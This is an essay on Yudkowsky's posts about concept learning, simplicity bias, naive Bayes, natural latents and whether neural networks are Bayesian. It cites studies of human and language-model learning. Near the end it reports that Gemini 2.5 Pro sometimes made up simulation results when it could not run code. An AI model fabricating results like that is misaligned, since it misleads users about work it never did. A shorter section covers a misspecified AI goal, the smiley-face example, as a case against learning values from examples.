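Yudkowsky says 64 examples might be enough for forty attributes if each example eliminates half of the remaining concepts. For each attribute, a given day satisfies two of the three options, so only (2/3)^40 of the concepts, or about 1 in 11 million, classify the day as good. Learning that a random day is bad eliminates only those concepts, which is far fewer than half.

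A learner that can choose its own examples does much better. Starting from one good day, it can change a single attribute and ask whether the new day is also good. Each answer halves the number of remaining concepts, and forty answers identify the right one exactly.

For random examples there is a standard bound, which Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, also use. A sufficient number of examples is

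m = (1/ε) × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

where |H| is the number of concepts under consideration, ε is the error rate the learner will tolerate and δ is the tolerable chance of failure. The reasoning is that a concept with an error rate above ε has a probability of less than (1 − ε)^m of fitting m random examples by luck. Multiplying this by |H| gives an upper limit on the chance that any such concept survives, and the formula keeps that limit below δ.

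With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a learner needs about 470 examples for forty attributes. It can then be 95% confident that any concept that fits them all will be right about at least 90% of future days. That accuracy may not mean much, since if only one day in a thousand is good for tennis, the rule "never play" is right 99.9% of the time. The figure of 470 is seven times Yudkowsky's, but his argument still holds, because the same formula gives 7.6 trillion examples for a learner with no restriction, which is more than the number of possible days.

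### Why "simple" boundaries

Yudkowsky therefore amends his rule to say that people should draw "simple boundaries" around dense regions. Otherwise they could just list what they have already seen. Socrates is not shaped exactly like anyone who has drunk hemlock before, so nobody could use a list of past victims' exact shapes to predict that hemlock would kill him.

Yudkowsky says this is why words have intensions as well as extensions. A word's extension is the set of things it applies to, and its intension is the rule for deciding whether something belongs in that set. A reader added that a rule can also convey a concept that no finite number of examples fully determines. For instance, a short computer program can fully specify the concept "strings with as many 0s as 1s".

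Yudkowsky admits that the amended rule is "a bit chicken-and-eggish". In full detail every object is unique, so nobody can say where observations are dense until they have decided which differences to ignore. Anyone who already knew all the probabilities wouldn't need boundaries. A learner can get around this circularity by starting with rough categories, using them to estimate densities, and then redrawing the categories. But it has to start with some bias that it didn't get from the data.

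A larger gap in the argument is that the counting shows only that a learner must consider few concepts, not that they must be simple. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a small set of only complicated rules has exactly the same guarantee as an equally small set of simple ones. In the tennis example, 109 random lists of days would satisfy the bound just as well as Mitchell's 109 concepts. Choosing simple concepts does guarantee a small set, because there are few short descriptions.

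There are two further reasons to favour simple concepts. First, Yudkowsky points out that minds have limited computing power, so they can't store or apply a concept that consists of a trillion separate entries. Second, the small set has to include something close to the truth, and 109 random lists almost certainly would not. The second reason assumes that the world's regularities are mostly simple, which counting cannot prove.

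### Simple in which language?

Simplicity, like code length, depends on the choice of language. Suppose we call a day "matched" if it is warm and calm or cold and windy. In English, "matched" is a more complicated concept than "calm". But for someone whose basic words were "warm" and "matched", "calm" would be the more complicated one, because they would have to define a calm day as one that is warm and matched or cold and unmatched.

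The usual defence is to measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other, so switching languages changes these lengths by at most a constant. But Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that, although the constant for two fixed languages matters less as the data grow, someone can choose two languages that make the difference as large as they like for any particular piece of data. Everyday concepts have short descriptions, so the constant can easily be much larger than the lengths being measured.

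A preference for simple concepts is therefore partly a bet that one's language suits the world. Vocabulary also matters to Yudkowsky because a new word makes one more concept easy to consider. There are so many possible concepts that even singling one out for attention takes evidence. He compares introducing "wiggin" for no reason to a detective suggesting, without evidence, that a particular stranger is the murderer.

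### Does a learner have to rule anything out?

Yudkowsky's learner succeeds by ruling out most concepts in advance, but modern neural networks succeed without doing so. In a 2017 experiment that Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave the training images in a standard dataset random labels. Networks learned these labels almost perfectly, so they were able to represent arbitrary lists. Yet the same networks classified new images well when trained on the true labels.

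*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) explains this by a "soft" inductive bias, under which the learner allows every possibility but favours the simpler ones that fit the data. A polynomial with 150 powers of x behaves the same way if higher powers are penalised more. It fits a straight line to points that lie on one, but it can also bend to fit pure noise. In a test on three problems, a 15th-order polynomial with this kind of penalty did at least as well as ordinary 2nd-order and 15th-order polynomials for every amount of data.

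In another version of the sample bound, the learner gives each concept h a weight P(h) before seeing any data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. For a concept that fits every example, 1/P(h) replaces |H| in the bound. If the weight is 2^(−L), where L is the length of the concept's description in bits, a 20-bit concept needs about 169 examples at the same tolerances as before. Twenty bits is roughly enough to name three of the forty attributes and give their values. All 2^(2^40) concepts remain possible, but one with no pattern would again need trillions of examples. So Yudkowsky was right that a learner needs a strong bias, but the bias doesn't have to exclude any concept outright.

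Mingard and colleagues measured such a bias in small networks with seven binary inputs, which allow 128 input combinations and 2^128 possible functions. After training on 64 combinations, 2^64 functions still fit, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the other 64. The networks did much better when the target function was simple. To find out why, the team set the networks' parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which functions resulted. They measured a function's complexity by how far a compression algorithm could shorten its list of outputs. The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, but the probability of each one fell exponentially at almost exactly the same rate.

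They then weakened the bias by drawing the random parameters from a wider range. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, yet the networks predicted simple targets significantly worse than before. Even a preference that strong can be too weak, because there are so many complex functions. Both versions did badly on very complex targets.

The London Institute's *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (2026) reports a proof by Thomas Fink that, in one simplified layered system, adding layers makes the probability of an output fall exponentially with its complexity. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites evidence that the strength of the bias towards simple outputs also depends on the activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input). It also searches for activation functions that give better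 biases.

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that networks have this bias but deny that it explains why networks predict well. They know of no theorem connecting an individual model's simplicity with good predictions. Bounds like Wilson's hold for any weights chosen in advance, including weights that favour complicated concepts, and they are useful only if the concepts that fit the data turn out to have high weights. The success of simple concepts therefore still needs an explanation. The world may be simple in the relevant way, or people may collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. This objection is correct and applies equally to Yudkowsky's "simple boundaries". The experiments are good evidence that a bias towards simplicity suits many real problems, but they don't show that it must suit them.

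### Do people find simple concepts easier?

People seem to share the bias. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) measured a concept's complexity by the length of the shortest logical formula for it, counting each mention of a feature. "Large and dark, or large and light" shortens to "large", which has length 1. "Large and dark, or small and light" can't be shortened, so its length is 4.

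A 1961 study compared six kinds of concept, each dividing eight objects into two groups of four. Feldman found that their shortest formulas had lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matched the order of difficulty in the original experiment, including the three-way tie. He then tested 41 kinds of concept on 215 people. They spent 10 to 20 seconds looking at pictures of imaginary amoebas, sorted into examples and non-examples of a species, and then classified the amoebas one by one. Accuracy fell as the formulas got longer. People also did better when the smaller group was labelled as the examples, which complexity can't explain, because a concept and its opposite have formulas of the same length. Formula length and this labelling effect together accounted for about half of the variation in performance.

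Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, used Minimum Description Length to extend the work to features that vary continuously. Fourteen people played a video game in which they had to tell friendly spaceships from enemy ones by two measurements. Fass and Feldman described each of 12 concepts as a set of rectangles on a grid, and the length of the description accounted for 38% of the variation in performance. They acknowledge that a different descriptive language would have given different lengths. The success of both studies suggests that their descriptive languages have something in common with the one people think in, though much of the variation remains unexplained.

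Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, ran a similar test on language models. They made up a word, "bnik", for a quantity such as "more than half" or "between 5 and 10". Each model saw ten positive and ten negative examples in its prompt, then judged a new case. As the number of logical and arithmetical operations in the concept rose from one to five, average accuracy fell from 90% to 74% for Qwen2-72B and from 83% to 66% for the smaller Gemma 2-9B.

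Lower accuracy on complex rules could mean only that they are harder to compute. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) tested whether GPT-4 prefers simple rules by giving it examples that fitted both a simple rule and a complex one. The simple rule labelled a string of 0s and 1s with its first symbol, and the complex rule labelled it with the majority among three particular symbols. GPT-4 followed the simple rule, but switched to the complex one when the examples fitted only that rule.

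### Smiling faces

Yudkowsky applied the argument to AI in *Magical Categories*, a post of 24 August 2008. The American computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that simple machines could learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and that engineers could then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic goal. Yudkowsky objected that pictures of smiling people are examples of both human happiness and smile-shaped things in general. A powerful machine that had learned the wrong concept might fill space with microscopic smiley faces. The training pictures would not rule out that concept, because none of them shows a microscopic smiley face, so which concept the machine learned would depend on its inductive bias.

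Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was assuming an absurdly poor version of the proposal. He argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a recogniser of human expressions that is more accurate than people and won't be fooled by tiny smiley faces. This is a reasonable prediction about what machines will be able to tell apart. But a high score on human faces measures accuracy only on the kinds of case in the test, and Yudkowsky was worried about cases that nobody thought to include.

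Hibbard's hope is more plausible if machines generalise from examples as people do. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) compared language models with people on 112 rules for objects of different sizes, colours and shapes, and concluded that the models' learning resembles ours. The GPT-4 experiment supports Yudkowsky, since the model chose the simpler rule when nothing in the examples indicated that it was the intended one. Further examples corrected the mistake, but only because the researchers already knew which two rules to distinguish.

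## How a category predicts properties not yet seen

A simple category that covers a dense region of thingspace lets people guess properties they haven't observed. In *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes*, the last of the four posts, Yudkowsky explains that this is easy because, in a good category, an object's properties stop being evidence about one another once we know the object's category.

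### Screening off

Yudkowsky returns to the eight-state X and the four-state Y, which are either both odd or both even, and adds a third variable, Z, which is the answer to "odd or even?" On their own, X, Y and Z have 3, 2 and 1 bits of entropy, and each pair shares 1 bit of mutual information. The joint entropy of all three is 4 bits, because X and Y together have 4 bits and Z adds none. Adding the separate entropies and subtracting the mutual information of each pair gives 3 + 2 + 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 3 bits, which is too low.

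The mistake is to subtract the same fact too many times. X tells us about Y only by telling us whether both are odd, and the subtractions for Z already cover that. Yudkowsky's corrected formula is

H(X,Y,Z) = H(X) + H(Y) + H(Z) − I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z) − I(X;Y|Z).

The last term is the conditional mutual information, the average number of bits we learn about Y from X when we already know Z. Here it is zero. If we know that both are even, learning that Y is in state 4 doesn't help us guess whether X is in state 2, 4, 6 or 8. The formula then gives 4 bits, as it should.

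Yudkowsky introduces the formula with "I believe", but it holds for any three variables. We can learn the three one at a time:

H(X,Y,Z) = H(Z) + H(X|Z) + H(Y|X,Z),

where H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Z. Learning Z removes I(X;Z) bits of uncertainty about X, so H(X|Z) = H(X) − I(X;Z). Learning Z and then X removes I(Y;Z) and then I(X;Y|Z) bits of uncertainty about Y, so H(Y|X,Z) = H(Y) − I(Y;Z) − I(X;Y|Z). Putting these into the first line gives Yudkowsky's formula.

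When I(X;Y|Z) is zero, X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, and Z "screens off" X from Y. A third variable can also make two independent variables dependent. If we toss two fair coins, seeing one doesn't help us predict the other. But once we know whether they match, seeing one is enough to work out the other, so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit. In the same way, a badly chosen category can make independent properties dependent.

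### Eleven numbers instead of thirty-one

Yudkowsky's main example has five properties: speaking a language, having two arms and ten digits, wearing clothes, being vulnerable to hemlock, and having red blood. Each is evidence for the others, so something that speaks Chinese probably wears clothes. No single property screens off the rest, however. If something talks but wears no clothes, it may be a human nudist, whom Yudkowsky calls Nude Nellie, so its speech still tells us something about its blood. (One reader thought a parrot was a better explanation.)

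The category "human" may predict unseen properties when single properties don't. Fred lost a finger in a volcano accident, but he is no more likely than anyone else to be a nudist, and Nellie's nudity doesn't make her less likely to speak. If this holds for all the other properties, we only need to track the probability that the thing is human, and can use it to predict whatever we haven't seen. This method is called naive Bayes because its assumption usually isn't quite true. For example, a human who can't speak is probably a baby, and babies can't walk either.

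The assumption greatly reduces how many probabilities are needed. Five yes-or-no properties have 32 combinations, and a full table of their probabilities needs 31 numbers, since the last one follows from the others. With a category that has two values, such as human or not human, naive Bayes needs 11 numbers, one for how common humans are and two for each property. With forty properties, it needs 81 numbers instead of about 1.1 trillion. *Naive Bayes 1*, a set of university course notes by Fleck, gives a case where the approximation is reasonable. People who own a music stand are much more likely than others to own a violin, but among musicians we may be able to treat the two as independent without much error.

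### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose half the objects in a barrel are bleggs and half are rubes, and we feel in the dark that one is furred and egg-shaped. Each sign occurs in 90% of bleggs and 10% of rubes, so each is nine times likelier for a blegg. Naive Bayes multiplies the even prior odds by 9 and by 9 again, which gives odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of 98.8%. If 98% of bleggs and 2% of rubes contain vanadium, the forecast for vanadium is

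(0.988 × 0.98) + (0.012 × 0.02) = 0.968,

or 96.8%. We get this forecast without ever having recorded how often furred, egg-shaped things contain vanadium.

Now suppose a machine in the factory adds fur to every egg-shaped object and to nothing else. Once we know the shape, the fur gives no new information, so the odds should be 9 to 1 and the forecast for vanadium 88.4%. Naive Bayes still gives odds of 81 to 1. With ten copies of the same sign, it would give odds of about 3.5 billion to 1.

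This overconfidence often doesn't change the classification, because 9 to 1 and 81 to 1 both favour a blegg. It can change the classification when other evidence favours a rube. If the object is red, and a rube is 20 times as likely as a blegg to be red, the correct odds are 20 to 9 in favour of a rube, but naive Bayes gives 81 to 20 in favour of a blegg.

### The same sum in a neural network

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

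log odds = log prior odds + the sum of the log likelihood ratios.

A likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a sign is for a blegg than for a rube. In the barrel example, each sign adds ln 9 = 2.20 to the log odds that an object is a blegg, for a total of 4.39. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), converts these log odds to a probability of 0.988.

An artificial neuron with a logistic response performs the same calculation. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through the S-curve. Yudkowsky is therefore right that a network with one central node for the category can be exactly equivalent to naive Bayes. He says the weights must match the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, "et cetera", without giving the details. The absence of fur is evidence too, so the input should be +1 for fur and −1 for no fur, with a weight of ln 9. The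 constant represents the prior odds and corrects for any sign whose presence and absence aren't equally strong evidence. The forecast for vanadium is then 0.02 + 0.96 × P(blegg), with no further S-curve needed.

The equivalence doesn't extend to the weights that training produces. Training such a neuron directly to tell bleggs from rubes yields whichever weights predict best. When fur always matches shape, any two weights that add up to ln 9 give the correct odds of 9 to 1. The trained neuron avoids the mistake that naive Bayes makes, but its weights no longer equal the log likelihood ratios of the separate signs. Neither method can handle a case where fur alone or an egg shape alone indicates a blegg, while both together or neither indicates a rube, because that requires more nodes.

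Yudkowsky also guesses that the logistic response often works well because it "lets the algorithm sneak in a little Bayesian reasoning". This looks less likely now, since most modern networks use other functions in their inner layers. But language models still use softmax, a version of the logistic function for many options, to produce the probabilities of the next word.

### Finding categories without labels

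A child or a machine often has to discover categories that nobody has pointed out. One reader of the post suggested looking for properties that still carry information about one another, then inventing a name for whatever variable makes them independent of one another once it is known. Another reader asked when such a variable exists.

There is always some Z that screens off each of an object's properties from the others, because Z can simply be the complete list of those properties. Anyone who knows the list has nothing left to learn about them. But a useful category also has to be compact, and this one isn't. In the "human" example, Z has 32 possible values, and recording how common each one is takes the same 31 numbers as the full table.

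The psychologist John Anderson built a theory of human categorisation on similar ideas in 1991, seventeen years before the post. According to *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan et al., 2026), Anderson assumed that objects fall into separate categories and that their features are independent within each one. In his model, people try to predict features as accurately as they can. They keep only one grouping of objects in mind and update it after each new object, and a parameter controls how readily they start a new category.

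An experiment that the psychologists Medin and Schaffer published in 1978 shows that people don't simply add up cues. Thirty-two people learned to sort geometric figures into categories A and B. The figures differed in form, size, colour and position, each with two possible values, so four digits can describe each figure:

| Category | Figures that people learned |
|---|---|
| A | 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111 |
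| B | 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000 |

The figures 1110 and 1010 differ only in size, and 1 is the more typical size for an A. If people classified figures by adding up separate cues, they should therefore recognise 1110 as an A at least as easily as 1010. Naive Bayes, with frequencies taken from these nine figures, gives 1110 odds of being an A that are 1.5 times those of 1010. Yet people were more accurate on 1010. Medin and Schaffer attributed this to people comparing each figure with examples they remember. Changing one feature of 1010 can produce either of two other As but no B, while changing one feature of 1110 can produce one other A or either of two Bs.

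This is evidence against using naive Bayes with one category for each label, but independence may still hold within smaller categories. MacLellan and colleagues use Cobweb, which arranges concepts in a tree, with broad categories at the top and individual examples at the bottom. It treats features as independent within each concept and arranges the tree to maximise the mutual information between concepts and features, an aim based on Corter and Gluck's category utility. Its predictions combine many concepts from different levels, so they aren't a simple sum of cues.

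Cobweb correctly predicted that people would do better on 1010, and its predictions for that experiment were nearly identical to those of Medin and Schaffer's own model. On Medin and Schaffer's first experiment, the rank correlation between Cobweb's predictions and people's confidence ratings was 0.95, compared with 0.91 for Anderson's model. This difference is weak evidence that Cobweb is the better theory, because the test had only 12 figures and the team chose one parameter to fit the data.

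The tree may also explain how people's categories change with practice. In a 1998 experiment by Smith and Minda, 16 people sorted nonsense words into two categories, each with an exception that looked as if it belonged to the other. People got the exceptions wrong at first and began to get them right about halfway through 560 trials. Cobweb can reproduce this because it starts with broad categories and makes separate concepts for the exceptions once it has seen them often enough. But the timing depends on the same parameter, and with a low enough value Cobweb gets the exceptions right from the start.

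### Natural latents

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that "clusters in thingspace" is a metaphor for conditional independence. He means independence between the objects in a cluster, whereas Yudkowsky's post is about the properties of a single object. Weighing one blegg helps us predict the weight of the next if we don't know how much bleggs weigh, but not once we know the average and spread for all bleggs.

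This offers an answer to the complaint that nobody can find clusters without first choosing axes and distances. In Wentworth's view, a learner can start with raw data, such as camera pixels, and look for features that make different parts of the data independent of one another. One reply was that people probably also have built-in assumptions about which features to look for. That seems right, since any learner needs an inductive bias.

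*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) developed the idea into a theorem about two observers, Alice and Bob. They make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. A latent Λ is "natural" if it satisfies mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0. Redundancy means that either part alone determines Λ, so H(Λ|X₁) = H(Λ|X₂) = 0. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are two distant parts of a gas at equilibrium, the temperature is a natural latent. Someone can measure it in either part, and once they know it, the details of one part don't help them predict the details of the other. Yudkowsky's odd-or-even variable also meets both conditions exactly.

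If Alice's latent is natural, she can work it out from Bob's whenever Bob's latent screens off X₁ from X₂. Bob's latent must then capture everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, including Alice's latent, which can be determined from either one. Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ screens itself off from X₂. To work out her latent from his, Alice must be able to work it out from X₁ and, by the same argument, from X₂, which is the redundancy condition. This condition keeps a latent compact, because a copy of X₁ usually contains details that can't be recovered from X₂.

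Ordinary categories meet these conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for small errors, measured in bits. In the barrel example, one sign leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether an object is a blegg, and two independent signs leave 0.26 bits on average. A category is therefore closer to natural if each part of the object shows many signs of the category.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know some quantity that either one alone determines. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, so it doesn't completely remove the need to choose what to compare.

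Natural latents also come in a looser kind, which may be partly random and is easier to find in data. It consists of three variables, each of which screens off the other two from each other. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof that wherever a looser latent exists, a stricter one does too, at least approximately, but the proof had an invalid step. *Redux* (2026) supplied a new one.

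As evidence that actual minds share natural latents, Wentworth and Lorell point out that people learn words from a handful of examples and that different neural networks develop similar internal representations. The evidence from networks is weaker than it looks, because they learn from similar collections of photographs and text made by people. They may be picking up the categories that people use, which other kinds of mind might not share.

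### Do neural networks turn out to be Bayesian?

Yudkowsky ends the post with a forecast about neural networks, whose enthusiasts sometimes boasted that nobody knew how they worked. He writes that if such a method works, it "will turn out to have Bayesian structure". He expects Bayesians to explain exactly how it works, "even attaching understandable meanings to the learned network weights".

The first part of the forecast follows partly from how people train networks. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) shows that the exact Bayesian forecast best satisfies the usual training objective, which penalises a network by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. This holds for any network design, but it doesn't guarantee that a real network will reach the Bayesian forecast.

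They tested whether real networks do this by using puzzles with known answers. In one puzzle, a hidden rule pairs each of 20 symbols with a different one of 20 outputs. After seeing four pairs, an ideal reasoner considers the other 16 outputs equally likely for a new symbol, which is 4 bits of uncertainty. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible rules and the training used only 100,000 examples, so memorising rules would not help. Small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, matched the ideal uncertainty to within about a thousandth of a bit. Plain layered networks of similar capacity did far worse. *Universal priors* (2026) similarly reports that a transformer trained on statistical estimation problems came very close to the ideal Bayesian answer for problems like those in its training.

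These are controlled tasks, and *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that such results don't prove that language models perform Bayesian inference on arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) found that language models update their beliefs in a roughly Bayesian way, but that a rule that gradually discounts older evidence describes the updates better. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, an observation from ten steps ago would count 35% as much as a new one. Discounting makes sense in a changing world, like the one in the paper's tests, but wastes evidence in a stable one.

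Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested models on sorting fictional proteins into eight classes after up to six experiments. The prompt gave the models all the probabilities they needed. The correct method is to multiply the prior probability of each class by the likelihood of each result given that class, as in naive Bayes. Without a reasoning step, every model's final probability for the true class was at least 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal Bayesian.

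In a harder version, the likelihoods had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly proposed a simulation, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes made up the results. When it could, it matched the ideal here too. Models can thus carry out Bayesian inference as a person with a textbook and a computer can. This doesn't show that the network itself has a Bayesian structure, which was the subject of Yudkowsky's forecast. His forecast has held up well for small networks on well-defined prediction tasks, but only roughly for large language models.

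The forecast about understandable weights has fared worse. Eighteen years after the post, researchers can say what some of the activity inside a large network represents, but nobody can yet read its weights as Yudkowsky expected. There has been success on a small scale. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a network called Mamba to track a process with five hidden states, the activity in its last layer formed five clusters, one for each state. For large models, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work, because a complete account has proved difficult and the company has more urgent safety problems, such as finding out why its models misbehave. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, though the results aren't yet reliable enough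 to be a main line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier.
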